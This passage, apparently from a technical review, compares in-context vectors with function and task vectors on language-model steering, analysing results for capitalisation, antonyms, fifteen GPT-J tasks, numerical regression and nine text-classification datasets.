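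With plain pairs, the ICV did no better than no steering. Brumley and colleagues found this curious because Liu, Ye, Xing and Zou had reported that ICVs could change the formatting of text, including the capitalisation of first letters. The prompts may explain the difference. If the original formatting tests used the word "Paraphrase:", as the detoxification tests did, the model already had an instruction to repeat the input, and the vector only had to change the capitalisation.

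Question-and-answer pairs raised the score to 66.5%, which closes 55% of the gap between the unsteered model's score and the function vector's. They also left the text intact, although they had damaged it on detoxification.

### What the two kinds of pair contain

Here are both formats for the word "river":

| Format | Unwanted text | Wanted text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pair | river | River |
| Question-and-answer pair | Q: river A: The Earth | Q: river A: River |

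"The Earth" stands for a random string of one to five words. Brumley and colleagues took their strings from repeng, the open-source steering library that bamdad examined. *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, a post on vgel.me by the library's developer, shows that repeng uses simple statements of fact cut off after a few words, including "The Earth".

With plain pairs, the difference vector is

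$$\Delta_{\text{plain}} = H(\text{River}) - H(\text{river})$$

$\Delta_{\text{plain}}$ is the change in the model's internal state when the word it has just read has a capital letter. The model processes the lowercase and capitalised forms separately, in texts that contain no instruction, question or answer. Adding $\Delta_{\text{plain}}$ to a prompt about "garden" may make the model treat the text as if it contained capitalised words, which is different from asking it to write "Garden" next. The same kind of shift works better for tone, because a text that has been polite so far will probably continue politely, while a capital letter on one word has little bearing on the next word.

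Antonyms raise a further difficulty. Suppose that adding some vector $a$ to the representation of any word gave the representation of its opposite. Since "old" and "young" are opposites of each other, $a$ would have to satisfy

$$w_{\text{old}} + a = w_{\text{young}} \quad\text{and}\quad w_{\text{young}} + a = w_{\text{old}}$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $2a = 0$, so $a$ would be zero and the two words would have the same representation. Todd and colleagues use this argument to show that a function vector for antonyms can't work just by adding the same vector to every word's representation. It must trigger a computation in later layers that depends on the word in the prompt.

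If a set of plain antonym pairs includes both "old" with "young" and "young" with "old", the two difference vectors are exact opposites and their mean is zero. The principal direction does not vanish, because it depends on squared projections, but it gives only the line between "old" and "young", not which way to move along it. Synonyms pose a different problem, because the two words do not differ in any consistent way. A country and its capital have a roughly constant relation in language models, so plain pairs might work better there. Brumley and colleagues report plain-pair scores only for capitalisation.

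In the question-and-answer format, the difference vector is

$$\Delta_{\text{QA}} = H(\text{Q: river A: River}) - H(\text{Q: river A: The Earth})$$

The question and the layout appear on both sides and largely cancel, leaving the contrast between the right answer and an arbitrary answer to the same question. Part of this contrast comes from the word "River" itself, which changes from pair to pair and should mostly average out. Another part comes from the relation between answer and question, which is the same in every pair and is what the researcher wants. The format also solves the problem with antonyms. "Young" as an answer to "old" and "old" as an answer to "young" are both right answers, so their difference vectors no longer have to point in opposite directions.

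The random strings add another difference that all the pairs share. In the examples from vgel.me, both texts of a pair end with the same cut-off phrase and differ only in an earlier instruction, such as whether to speak as an honest or an untruthful person, so the phrase cancels out. In the mapping pairs, the phrase appears only in the unwanted text. If the strings are mostly fragments like "The Earth", the pairs also contrast a finished, relevant answer with an unfinished, irrelevant one, and the vector will include that contrast.

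Such a vector would raise the score on any task where the answer has to come first, even if the vector contained nothing about the particular mapping. A simple control would be to add the capital cities vector to the antonym prompts. If the model then got more antonyms right, part of each ICV's gain would come from a general push to answer directly. Brumley and colleagues do not report such a test.

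A vector could do well on capitalisation even if it held no information about capital letters. "River" and the last word of "The Earth" are both capitalised, so the two sides of the pair may hardly differ in letter case. The main difference would then be that one side repeats the question's word and the other is unrelated to it. A model that starts its reply by repeating the word will often capitalise it anyway, because replies usually start with a capital letter. Counting how often the steered model repeated the word in lower case would help to show whether the vector encodes capitalisation or only repetition.

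It is also hard to tell which change produced the improvement from 25.9% to 66.5%. The second format both adds the question-and-answer layout and replaces the uncapitalised word with a random string. Pairing "Q: river A: river" with "Q: river A: River" would change only the layout. The number of pairs may have differed too, since the first experiments followed the original method of using five pairs, while Brumley and colleagues tried various numbers with the second format and kept the best. They also tried several other formats and chose the second because it tended to give the strongest vectors on mapping tasks.

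### The same vectors inside sentences

For the third kind of prompt, Brumley and colleagues added the vectors they had already built to unfinished sentences. Accuracy generally fell for both methods, even though an answer could now appear anywhere in the output. With function vectors, accuracy remained well above the unsteered model's on all four tasks. ICVs still had an effect on some tasks but had little or no effect on others.

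Earlier results on GPT-J were better for function vectors. Todd and colleagues used five sentences for antonyms, the same five for capitalisation, and three for capital cities. In the table, each range runs from the sentence with the lowest score to the one with the highest:

| Task | Zero-shot, function vector (%) | Sentences, unsteered (%) | Sentences, function vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2 | 0.0–2.7 | 46.0–67.7 |
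| Capitalisation | 70.5 | 3.7–12.5 | 76.1–97.8 |
| Capital city | 83.2 | 3.9–23.2 | 56.7–72.4 |

Only capital cities show a clear loss. Scoring was easier for the sentences because the answer could appear anywhere in the first five tokens, or ten for capitals, so the two columns of function-vector scores are not strictly comparable. But the vector clearly made the model perform the task. Given the opening "A couple of years ago I visited Mongolia, and", the unsteered model wrote about a land of nomads, while the steered model placed the visitor in Ulaanbaatar.

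The antonym vector often led GPT-J to give an antonym even where the sentence required a synonym. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", the model supplied an antonym 52.7% of the time, as in "The word injure can be understood as a synonym for heal". This is strong evidence that the vector encodes the task, but it also means that steering can score highly when the resulting sentence is false.

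Newer models give similar results. *Steerable but Not Decodable* extracted function vectors from prompts in one template and tested them in other templates, including question-like, symbolic and natural-language ones.

On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the antonym vectors in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reached 73.8% accuracy in the template they came from and averaged 74.4% in the others. The largest drop on this model was 17.6 percentage points, for English-to-Spanish translation, and came mainly from a few templates that had produced weak vectors. These figures cover only tasks on which the vectors worked in their own template. Across six models, a vector's accuracy in its own template correlated strongly with its accuracy in other templates (0.80 to 0.93).

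If ICVs follow the same pattern, the tasks on which they failed in sentences should be the ones where they were already weakest with the question-and-answer prompts. Poor vectors, rather than the change of format, would then be the cause of the failures.

### Whether ICVs overfit to the format of their pairs

Brumley and colleagues favour the change of format as the explanation, which matches their view that ICVs overfit to the form of the pairs. The mapping results fit this view better than the detoxification results do. Question-and-answer pairs worked on question-and-answer prompts, but plain pairs did not, and sentences weakened the vectors again.

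But function vectors also come from prompts in the question-and-answer layout, and they worked better on sentences, so a mismatch in layout can't be enough to make steering fail. How each vector is added to the model may also matter. A function vector changes one layer at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. An ICV changes every layer at every token, so it also alters how the model represents the rest of the sentence, including the words that show what should come next.

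Each ICV's strength may also be a cause. If the researchers chose it using short question-and-answer prompts, it could be too high or too low for sentences. They could check this by repeating the search for the best strength on sentences. To test for overfitting more directly, they could build the pairs from sentences, for example by contrasting "If you ever travel to Italy, you have to visit Rome" with the same sentence ending in a random phrase. If ICVs overfit to format, these vectors should do better in sentences and worse on the question-and-answer prompts than the original ones.

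### How far the comparison reaches

Brumley and colleagues tuned only the ICVs, as they did on the behavioural tasks. This should have helped the ICVs, but the function vectors still did better, so their lead on mapping tasks is more secure than the ICVs' lead on tone. Tuning the function vectors too might have widened their lead. Varying the strength of function vectors produced incoherent text in this study, but *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports its transfer results at the best layer and strength for each task.

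A more serious limitation is that the comparison used only one model, Llama 2 7B, which was small even when Meta released it in 2023. Function vectors seem to work better on larger models. In tests by Todd and colleagues, function vectors had an average zero-shot accuracy over six tasks of 57.5% on GPT-J and 83.8% on Llama 2 70B. ICVs might gain more or less from size than function vectors do, and this comparison can't show which.

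Four tasks are too few to represent mapping tasks in general. Each takes a single word or name and returns another, and capitalisation depends on spelling rather than meaning. Brumley and colleagues warn that a larger set of tasks might change the result.

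## Fifteen language tasks and numerical functions

A test with more tasks and a different model gave nearly the opposite ranking. Saglam and colleagues compared ICVs with function vectors on fifteen language tasks, using GPT-J, the model on which Todd and colleagues had run many of their function-vector tests. With no examples in the prompt, the ICV had the higher average accuracy on fourteen of the tasks. Saglam and colleagues had no particular reason to favour ICVs, because both methods were baselines for their own new method, which learns how much weight to give each attention head.

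### The tasks and the scoring

Two tasks use the same antonym and synonym lists as the Llama 2 experiments, and two involve translating an English word into French or Spanish. Five are factual questions about the country of a landmark, the company behind a product, or the instrument, occupation or sport of a well-known person. In three others, the model has to sort a news story into one of four categories, label a film review positive or negative, or answer a commonsense question with the letter of one of five options. In the remaining three, the model has to name the person, place or organisation mentioned in a sentence.

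The zero-shot prompt is again the letter Q, the query and the letter A. An answer counts as correct if its first token matches that of the listed answer. Saglam and colleagues drew 256 queries at random for each test, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

Saglam and colleagues counted every query, whereas Todd and colleagues counted only those that GPT-J could answer after ten correct examples. This probably explains why function vectors look weaker here than in the original tests, scoring 35.2% on antonyms instead of 48.2%. The difference in counting would account for the gap if GPT-J gets about 73% of all the antonyms right after ten correct examples, which seems plausible. The check matters because a badly reproduced function vector would have been easy for the ICV to beat. They used the original code for function vectors but wrote their own for ICVs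 and task vectors.

### Results without examples

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the published 95% margins of error for the three kinds of vector:

| Task | Unsteered | Function vector | ICV | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News heading | 0.0 | 30.1 ± 5.7 | 33.6 ± 5.6 | 34.5 ± 5.0 |
| Antonym | 2.3 | 35.2 ± 5.9 | 46.4 ± 5.6 | 29.6 ± 6.0 |
| Commonsense question | 10.2 | 23.0 ± 5.2 | 28.9 ± 5.2 | 22.0 ± 4.0 |
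| English to French | 0.0 | 23.4 ± 5.2 | 40.2 ± 5.3 | 25.4 ± 5.1 |
| English to Spanish | 0.0 | 9.0 ± 3.5 | 16.5 ± 4.3 | 9.4 ± 2.9 |
| Landmark to country | 0.0 | 60.9 ± 6.0 | 62.7 ± 5.1 | 69.9 ± 6.0 |
| Person to instrument | 0.0 | 11.3 ± 3.9 | 17.1 ± 4.9 | 30.1 ± 3.5 |
| Person to occupation | 0.0 | 4.3 ± 2.5 | 17.2 ± 3.9 | 8.1 ± 5.8 |
| Person to sport | 0.0 | 2.7 ± 2.0 | 12.9 ± 3.5 | 12.6 ± 3.0 |
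| Product to company | 0.0 | 29.3 ± 5.6 | 43.0 ± 5.3 | 28.7 ± 5.6 |
| Review sentiment | 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 4.8 ± 1.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Synonym | 1.2 | 2.7 ± 2.0 | 14.2 ± 3.6 | 2.5 ± 3.3 |
| Person in sentence | 5.5 | 48.8 ± 6.2 | 49.9 ± 5.8 | 47.8 ± 5.3 |
| Place in sentence | 6.6 | 37.9 ± 6.0 | 26.4 ± 5.1 | 27.2 ± 4.7 |
| Organisation in sentence | 21.9 | 48.8 ± 6.2 | 52.5 ± 6.0 | 46.6 ± 4.3 |

On average across the fifteen tasks, the ICV scored 31%, the task vector 26%, the function vector 24% and the unsteered model 3%. The trained head-weighting method scored 41%.

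The ICV's lead over the function vector is clear on six tasks, where the ranges given by the margins don't overlap: French, occupations, sports, companies, sentiment and synonyms. On antonyms and Spanish the ranges overlap by 0.3 points, but requiring no overlap at all is stricter than necessary. If the two scores are independent, the margin for their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. For antonyms that is

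$$\sqrt{5.6^2 + 5.9^2} \approx 8.1$$

and the actual difference is 11.2 points, so this lead is probably real too, as is the one on Spanish. The function vector has an equally clear lead on finding the place in a sentence. The other six tasks are too close to call.

Nine of the fifteen ICV scores, but none of the function-vector scores, are impossible percentages of 256 answers. For example, the ICV score for antonyms is 46.4%, but 118 correct answers would give 46.1% and 119 would give 46.5%. Saglam and colleagues presumably averaged the ICV results differently, perhaps over several runs. Some of the ICV margins of error are also narrower than their formula gives for 256 answers, but recalculating them doesn't change which leads are clear.

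Task vectors beat ICVs on landmarks (70% to 63%) and instruments (30% to 17%), but only the lead on instruments is larger than the margin of error. Task vectors may also have been at a disadvantage because of where they were inserted. Their inventors replaced the hidden state of the arrow directly before the answer. These prompts have no arrow, so Saglam and colleagues treated the line break before the letter A as the separator, and the model still has to process the A and the colon after it before answering.

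### Facts that the model knows but doesn't give

On some of these tasks, a method can beat a function vector and still have low accuracy. GPT-J named the right sport for 12.9% of athletes with the ICV and no examples, compared with 85.5% with five examples and no vector.

According to the description of the experiments, the answers in those five examples were shuffled among themselves, so the examples weren't correct. The caption above the published results doesn't mention shuffling, but the scores are consistent with it. After five examples, the unsteered model picked out the right person from a sentence only 11.7% of the time, which would be surprisingly poor if the examples had been correct.

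GPT-J had therefore already learned most of the athletes' sports, and a list of athletes with shuffled sports was enough to make it name them. Such a list still shows that every answer is a sport, and the model can infer the obvious relation between a person and a sport. As in the Llama 2 prompts, some shuffled answers are still correct by chance, especially when several athletes play the same sport. For film reviews, if half are positive, about three of the five labels will still be right after shuffling.

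Jumbled examples without a vector beat the ICV without examples on nine of the fifteen tasks. The gap was especially wide on review sentiment, where the jumbled examples scored 75% and the ICV scored 5%. Always answering "positive" would score about 50% on a balanced set of reviews, so a model that scores 5% can't be giving either label very often. The ICV apparently failed to convey what kind of answer to give.

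The commonsense questions show a milder version of this problem. Picking one of the five letters at random would score 20%. The unsteered model scored 10%, so it must often have answered with something other than a letter. The ICV raised the score to 29%, and part of that gain may have come from making the model answer with a letter.

### Adding vectors to jumbled examples

Saglam and colleagues also added the vectors to the prompts with five shuffled examples:

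| Task | Unsteered (%) | Function vector (%) | ICV (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News heading | 67.2 | 66.0 | 64.7 |
| Antonym | 37.5 | 64.5 | 61.8 |
| Commonsense question | 18.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| English to French | 52.0 | 71.9 | 68.0 |
| English to Spanish | 36.7 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
| Landmark to country | 66.8 | 68.0 | 68.4 |
| Person to instrument | 52.7 | 48.4 | 53.2 |
| Person to occupation | 30.9 | 30.1 | 37.6 |
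| Person to sport | 85.5 | 86.3 | 83.3 |
| Product to company | 57.4 | 62.5 | 66.6 |
| Review sentiment | 74.6 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| Synonym | 6.2 | 10.5 | 14.6 |
| Person in sentence | 11.7 | 56.2 | 65.9 |
| Place in sentence | 23.4 | 43.4 | 47.4 |
| Organisation in sentence | 16.8 | 50.8 | 54.1 |

The ICV helped most on tasks where the shuffled examples obscure the rule. In the three tasks with names in sentences, a shuffled answer usually doesn't appear in its sentence, so the examples are misleading. The ICV raised accuracy on these tasks by 24 to 54 points. It made no difference larger than the margin of error on sports, landmarks, news and sentiment, where the examples already show most of the task.

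With examples, the ICV's lead over the function vector nearly disappeared. The ICV averaged 55% and the function vector 53%. The ICV was ahead on nine tasks and behind on six, but only the gap on finding persons was large enough to count as a difference. On antonyms, the ICV went from 11 points ahead without examples to three points behind with them.

One explanation is that much of the ICV's advantage without examples came from making GPT-J give the right kind of answer. Jumbled examples already do that, so the advantage would shrink when the prompt includes them. The same suspicion arose with the Llama 2 vectors, and the same control, adding one task's ICV to another task's prompts, would test it here.

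### Why GPT-J and Llama 2 gave different rankings

The two studies conflict directly on only two tasks, antonyms and synonyms. Brumley and colleagues found function vectors ahead on both, with and without shuffled examples, while Saglam and colleagues found ICVs ahead on both without examples. Capitalisation and capital cities, the other two tasks in the Llama 2 study, are missing from the GPT-J tests. The experiments also differed in several other ways:

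| | Llama 2 experiments | GPT-J experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 7 billion weights, with chat training | 6 billion weights, no chat training |
| Contrastive pairs | Right answer and random string | Unspecified |
| Number of pairs | Best of several for each task | Unspecified |
| Strength of the ICV | Best of several for each task | Apparently 0.1 |
| Correct answer | First word matches | First token matches |
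| Shuffled examples | Three | Five |

Scoring can't explain much of the disagreement. Matching only the first token is more lenient when an answer has several tokens, as many French words and company names do, but the antonym and synonym lists contain only words that GPT-J's tokenizer encodes as single tokens.

Tuning makes the disagreement harder to explain. The tuned ICV did worse on Llama 2, while the ICV in Saglam and colleagues' tests did better, although they mention a default strength of 0.1 for language and describe no search.

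The choice of model is a more plausible explanation. Todd and colleagues found function vectors considerably weaker on GPT-J than on the largest Llama 2 model. If they are also weaker on GPT-J than on the 7B chat model, an ICV could outperform them more easily on GPT-J. But this could be the whole explanation only if ICVs keep more of their effect on GPT-J than function vectors do, and no one has run both methods on both models.

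The pairs could matter even more. In the Llama 2 study, changing their format raised the ICV's capitalisation score from 26% to 67%. Saglam and colleagues do not explain which two texts made up a pair in either the main text or the appendix of the first version of their paper, from February 2025. The pairs could have contrasted a word with its antonym, a right answer with a wrong one, or a whole prompt of correct examples with a shuffled one. The last option would bring the ICV much closer to a function vector, because both would then come from prompts that demonstrate the task.

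Their ICV program may also differ from the one used on Llama 2 in whether it centres the differences or restores the length of the hidden states. They have released their code, so readers should be able to check both.

Saglam and colleagues credit the ICV's success to its use of a separate vector at each layer, as in their own method. This may help explain the GPT-J results, but the Llama 2 ICVs also had a separate vector at each layer and were outperformed. An earlier result on GPT-J suggests that using whole hidden states isn't enough by itself. Todd and colleagues averaged the hidden states at the end of prompts with correct examples and added the average at one layer. When the test prompt had no examples, this gave 9.5% accuracy over six tasks, compared with 57.5% for function vectors. Unlike that average, an ICV subtracts an unwanted text and acts at every layer, so either difference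 could explain its better results.

### Predicting the output of a numerical function

Saglam and colleagues also tested the vectors on models trained only on sequences of numbers. These models have the same design as GPT-2 but only 9.5 million weights, about 600 times fewer than GPT-J.

Each prompt contains inputs $x_i$, the output of some function $f$ for each of them, and a final input whose output the model has to predict. In the simplest case the function is linear:

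$$f(x) = w^\top x$$

Here $x$ and $w$ are lists of 20 numbers, and every prompt has a new random $w$. With lists of two numbers, a prompt might show that $(1, 1)$ gives 1 and $(3, 1)$ gives 5. The only $w$ that fits is $(2, -1)$, so the answer for $(2, 3)$ is 1. The other tests used linear functions with only three nonzero entries in $w$, and small two-layer neural networks.

To measure a vector's contribution, the researchers first had to stop the model from learning from its prompt. They did this with longer prompts, because shuffling the outputs would have left examples that fit no linear function and disrupted a model trained on linear functions. The models for linear functions had trained on up to 41 examples per prompt and now received up to 101, while the models for neural networks went from 101 to 201. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in a sequence, and the vectors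 for the later positions had received no training, so predictions there became worse. An in-context vector that contained the task should have kept them accurate.

Function vectors helped somewhat with linear functions, but ICVs made predictions worse. At the default strength of 0.1, the ICV did slightly worse than no steering. The researchers then tried other strengths and chose 1.5 as the least harmful, but the ICV still often increased the error compared with no steering.

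Saglam and colleagues tuned the function vector more than the ICV. They added the function vector at three layers instead of one, built it from 35 attention heads instead of 10, and inserted dummy examples into the prompt. For the ICV, they adjusted only the strength, reasoning that it already acted at every layer and token. The function vector's benefit was still limited. They compared the model's last hidden states with those of a model working within its trained length, using a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. The function vector reduced the difference from 1.10 to 0.65 for linear functions but increased it from 0.10 to 0.22 for neural networks.

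### Why numerical functions are a severe test

The rule for antonyms is the same for every word, so a vector built from some words can help with others. In the regression test, however, each prompt has its own function, so an ICV built from several functions can't contain the $w$ of the next prompt. If one function has $w = (2, -1)$ and another has $w = (-2, 1)$, their average is $(0, 0)$, which predicts zero for every input. The ICV could at most convey that the functions are linear, which the model already learned in training.

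An ICV built from each prompt's own examples could in principle contain $w$, but the usual scaling to length one would lose the magnitude of $w$. Suppose that the difference vectors share a component $Aw$, where $A$ is a fixed matrix. Doubling $w$ doubles both the function's outputs and $Aw$, but after scaling, the ICV would be the same for both functions. The paper doesn't specify whether the researchers built a new ICV for each function, or what counted as the wanted and unwanted sides of a pair when the data were numbers.

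Dong (2026), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, predicts that a single task vector fails on mappings of high rank and confirms this on practical language models. The rank of a linear mapping is the number of independent directions in its output. Task vectors fail on the linear functions here because $w$ changes from prompt to prompt, not because of rank. Each function turns 20 numbers into a single number, so its rank is at most one.

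The long prompts add a problem unrelated to representing the task. In the language tests, the model lacks correct examples and the vector has to make up for their absence. Here the prompt still contains all the examples, and they are correct, but the model can't use them properly because the prompt extends to positions it wasn't trained on. Saglam and colleagues also used LoRA to adjust about 197,000 weights on full-length prompts, which brought no notable improvement either. An ICV could therefore fail this test because it doesn't repair the handling of long prompts, regardless of what information about the function it contains.

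## Sorting texts into categories

When Saglam and colleagues had GPT-J label film reviews with an ICV and no examples, it gave the right label only 5% of the time, apparently because it seldom answered with a label. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their text classification test by comparing only the probabilities of the allowed labels, such as "positive" and "negative", and picking the highest, even if the model gave other text a higher probability. A vector can therefore raise the score only by making the correct label more probable relative to the other labels.

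The tests used Llama 2 7B and 500 texts from each of nine datasets. Four datasets cover sentiment or emotion: two sets of film reviews to label positive or negative (SST-2 and MR), one set to grade on a five-point scale from terrible to great (SST-5), and dialogues to label happy, sad, angry or other (EmoC). Two cover topic, with news stories to sort into four categories (AGNews) and encyclopaedia entries to sort into 14 (DBPedia). For the other three, the task is to identify what kind of answer a question needs (TREC), whether a sentence is subjective (Subj) or whether a post is hateful (HateSpeech18). Each method used five labelled examples per category, except on DBPedia, where GPU memory allowed only one.

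### A sentence and its label as a contrastive pair

A labelled review has no unwanted version, so Li and colleagues had to adapt the ICV. They used the sentence as the unwanted text and its label as the wanted one. For a favourable review, the difference vector might be

$$\Delta = H(\text{positive}) - H(\text{A warm and funny film.})$$

A review and the label "positive" make an odder contrast than a rude sentence and its polite rewrite, because the label comments on the review instead of restating it. Subtracting one from the other mixes the change from a whole sentence to a label word, which every pair shares, with the particular label, which varies from pair to pair. Classification depends on matching each text to the right label, and these pairs are poorly suited to capturing that.

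The mean of the difference vectors contains no information about which label goes with which sentence, because shuffling the labels among the sentences would not change it. The principal direction could contain some, but it will mostly follow the step shared by all the pairs if that step is the largest part of the differences. Centring the differences first would remove the shared step and could leave a direction that separates positive from negative labels. Adding that direction to every prompt would be worse, because it would push all reviews towards the same label.

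Two studies of in-context learning draw a similar distinction, between *task recognition* and *task learning*. For classification, *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) defines recognition as working out which labels are possible and learning as choosing the right one for a given text. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) builds vectors from the attention heads responsible for each. In Qwen models, vectors from the recognition heads had no advantage over the others. The paper's explanation is that these models already recognise the task without examples. The shared step in the sentence-and-label pairs looks more like recognition than learning. Li and colleagues' scoring already restricts the model to the possible labels.

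### Gains on the nine datasets

The ICV nevertheless raised accuracy on every dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, with the ICV strength that worked best:

| Dataset | Unsteered | ICV | Best strength | Task vector | Li and colleagues' method | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 83.0 | 86.3 | 0.01 | 81.4 | 87.7 | 94.4 |
| MR | 73.6 | 84.0 | 0.02 | 82.3 | 87.7 | 93.2 |
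| SST-5 | 27.0 | 33.5 | 0.02 | 26.0 | 39.1 | 41.7 |
| EmoC | 41.8 | 49.2 | 0.02 | 44.6 | 63.7 | 75.5 |
| AGNews | 70.2 | 72.4 | 0.0001 | 79.7 | 85.5 | 85.7 |
| DBPedia | 72.0 | 73.6 | 0.001 | 89.5 | 90.2 | 96.6 |
| TREC | 50.0 | 63.8 | 0.02 | 65.7 | 78.6 | 77.3 |
| Subj | 51.4 | 56.6 | 0.02 | 58.6 | 73.8 | 52.6 |
| HateSpeech18 | 54.2 | 60.6 | 0.02 | 67.7 | 69.9 | 70.2 |
| Average | 58.13 | 64.44 | | 66.16 | 75.12 | 76.37 |

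On average, the ICV closed about a third of the gap between the unsteered model and the model with demonstrations. It helped most on question types (50.0% to 63.8%) and MR film reviews (73.6% to 84.0%), and least on the two topic datasets. It beat the demonstrations only on Subj, where they hardly helped.

The task vector's higher average comes entirely from the topic datasets, AGNews and DBPedia. Without them, the ICV averages 62.0% and the task vector 60.9%. The ICV was ahead only on the four datasets about sentiment and emotion. Its success with tone doesn't explain this gain, because shifting the tone of every review in the same direction wouldn't help a model tell good reviews from bad ones.

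The vector may help by correcting a bias towards one label. Suppose a model scores each review by how much more likely "positive" is than "negative", and answers "positive" when the score is above zero. If two favourable reviews score 1 and −1 and two unfavourable ones score −3 and −4, the model gets three of the four right. Adding 2 to every score gives 3, 1, −1 and −2, which makes all four answers correct. The reviews are still in the same order, so the model is no better at judging them, but the cut-off now falls between the two groups. A constant vector could have this effect even if it contained no information about which reviews are favourable.

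The results on film reviews are consistent with this explanation. SST-2 and MR both draw on reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and use the same prompt, yet the unsteered model did nine points worse on MR. With the ICV, the difference fell to two points. Counting how often the model chose each label before and after steering would test the explanation directly, but Li and colleagues don't report those counts.

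The ICV results also varied little with the choice of examples. Over five random draws, the standard deviation was at most 1.5 points on any dataset, compared with up to 5.8 for demonstrations. This is partly because the label words in the pairs are the same in every draw and only the sentences change.

### Tuning the strength for each dataset

Li and colleagues tuned the ICV's strength by hand on each dataset and reported the best result. They set aside 32 extra examples per task for choosing the task vector's layer, but mention none for choosing the ICV's strength. If they compared strengths on the same 500 texts they used for scoring, some of the ICV's gain is luck. At an accuracy of 64%, a score on 500 texts has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so luck could account for the small gains on the topic datasets, but not for the average gain of 6.3 points.

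The search may also have favoured the ICV over the task vector. With 32 examples, the standard error is about 8.5 points, so the choice of layer for the task vector would often have been wrong. Choosing the ICV's strength on 32 examples too would have been fairer and would probably have widened the task vector's lead.

The search includes strengths close to zero, at which the model behaves almost as if nothing had been added. A tuned ICV can therefore hardly score much below the unsteered model, even on a dataset where every larger strength reduces accuracy. This makes an improvement on all nine datasets less impressive than it sounds.

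AGNews seems to be such a case, but at its best strength of 0.0001, accuracy was still 2.2 points higher than without steering, or about 11 more correct stories out of 500. A strength that small should change hardly any answers unless the vector was very long. Rounding or some other difference in how the program ran the steered model might have changed a few close decisions. Running the same program with a strength of zero would show whether the vector contributed to the gain.

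The need for tuning is a serious drawback for someone with only ten labelled reviews, because ten examples can't reliably show which strength is best. A default of 0.02 would suit most of these datasets, but Li and colleagues don't report results for the other three at that strength, and it could hurt performance on news topics.

### Adding a vector or mixing it in

Li and colleagues' own method avoids the manual search. It runs the model on each demonstration separately, then averages the last-token outputs across demonstrations, once for the attention heads and once for the multilayer perceptron, giving two vectors per layer. It then mixes these vectors with the corresponding outputs for the new text. Four coefficients per layer control the mixture, 128 in all for Llama 2 7B, and the method fits them to the same demonstrations in one or two minutes on a GPU.

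Li and colleagues tested several simpler versions of this method, two of which are relevant to ICVs. In the first, the program could only add a positive multiple of each vector, without rescaling the model's own output. Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 63.6%, close to the ICV's 64.4%. In the second, the two coefficients had to sum to one, with a separate rescaling afterward, and accuracy was 71.4%. They conclude that it is important to be able to subtract a vector at some layers and to scale each part independently.

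The ICV may therefore lose accuracy because of how the program adds the vector as well as what the vector contains. With length restoration, the rescaling also shrinks the original state a little. But the mixture of state and vector can't be chosen separately for each layer, because one strength applies to all 32.

In the second version, Li and colleagues used whole hidden states instead of the separate outputs. Accuracy was 56.8%, slightly below the unsteered model, compared with 67.0% for attention outputs alone and 70.3% for perceptron outputs alone. They suggest that hidden states made the coefficients harder to fit because additions accumulate from layer to layer. ICVs also use whole hidden states and accumulate in the same way, but they improved accuracy by six points, so hidden states can be useful for classification. Subtracting one text's states from the other's may help by removing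 much of what they have in common, which an average of whole states keeps.

Another test also suggests that vectors of this kind hold little information about which labels match which texts. Building Li and colleagues' vectors from randomly labelled examples barely changed accuracy, but fitting the coefficients with random labels ruined it. All these tests used Li and colleagues' own method, so they only suggest what might limit an ICV.

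Much of the gain also seems to come from the fitted coefficients. Averaged over the nine individual scores on Llama 3 8B, the full method raised accuracy from 53% to 72%, level with demonstrations. The printed averages, 81% for both, don't match those scores. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) used the default coefficients instead of fitting them. On Llama 3.1 8B and eight of the same nine datasets, accuracy rose only from 63.5% to 66.4%, while demonstrations gave 82.7%.

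### Smaller gains on newer models

Li and colleagues tested the ICV on only one model. A broader test came from Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, who used five models and 12 datasets. Five of the datasets also appear in the Llama 2 test, and the new ones include multiple-choice science questions and true or false claims. The averages, in percent, are:

| Model | Unsteered | ICV | Task vector | Function vector | Demonstrations |
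|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 61.0 | 60.4 | 66.0 | 56.9 | 68.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.7 | 70.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.5 | 74.5 | 71.3 | 73.5 | 78.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.0 | 69.0 | 67.7 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 82.2 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 87.9 |

The ICV made a clear difference only on Mistral 7B, and about two thirds of that gain came from a single dataset, CREAK, which asks whether a claim is true. Accuracy on CREAK rose from 51.6% to 83.3%. Such a large rise from near chance suggests that Mistral could already distinguish many true claims from false ones but was giving nearly all of them the same answer, and that the ICV corrected this. The ICV did not do so reliably, since on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, Mistral scored 32.6% with and without it, although always answering "paraphrase" would apparently have scored about 68%.

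The gains on film reviews also disappeared, and the ICV slightly lowered SST-2 accuracy on all five models. These models already labelled 88% to 95% of the reviews correctly without help, so they had less to gain than Llama 2 7B.

The vector may also have been too weak. In nine of the 60 combinations of model and dataset, the ICV's accuracy was identical to the unsteered model's, with no variation over five runs. Woo and colleagues followed the settings in each method's original paper, but they don't give the ICV's strength, and the scores are consistent with two explanations. They may have used a fixed strength, in which case a higher one might have worked better, or they may have searched for the best strength and found it was close to zero, which would mean that adding the vector didn't help on those datasets.

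Woo and colleagues' own method, Attention-Patching, averaged 80.3% accuracy over the five models, slightly above demonstrations at 79.6%. It compares the model's attention outputs with and without demonstrations in the prompt, then learns to predict the difference from each token's state, so the correction varies with the text. On Llama 3.2 3B, they also tried adding only the average difference, which is a constant vector at each layer. Accuracy was 72.8%, just below the unsteered model's 73.5%, whereas adding only the part that varies with the text gave 80.6%.

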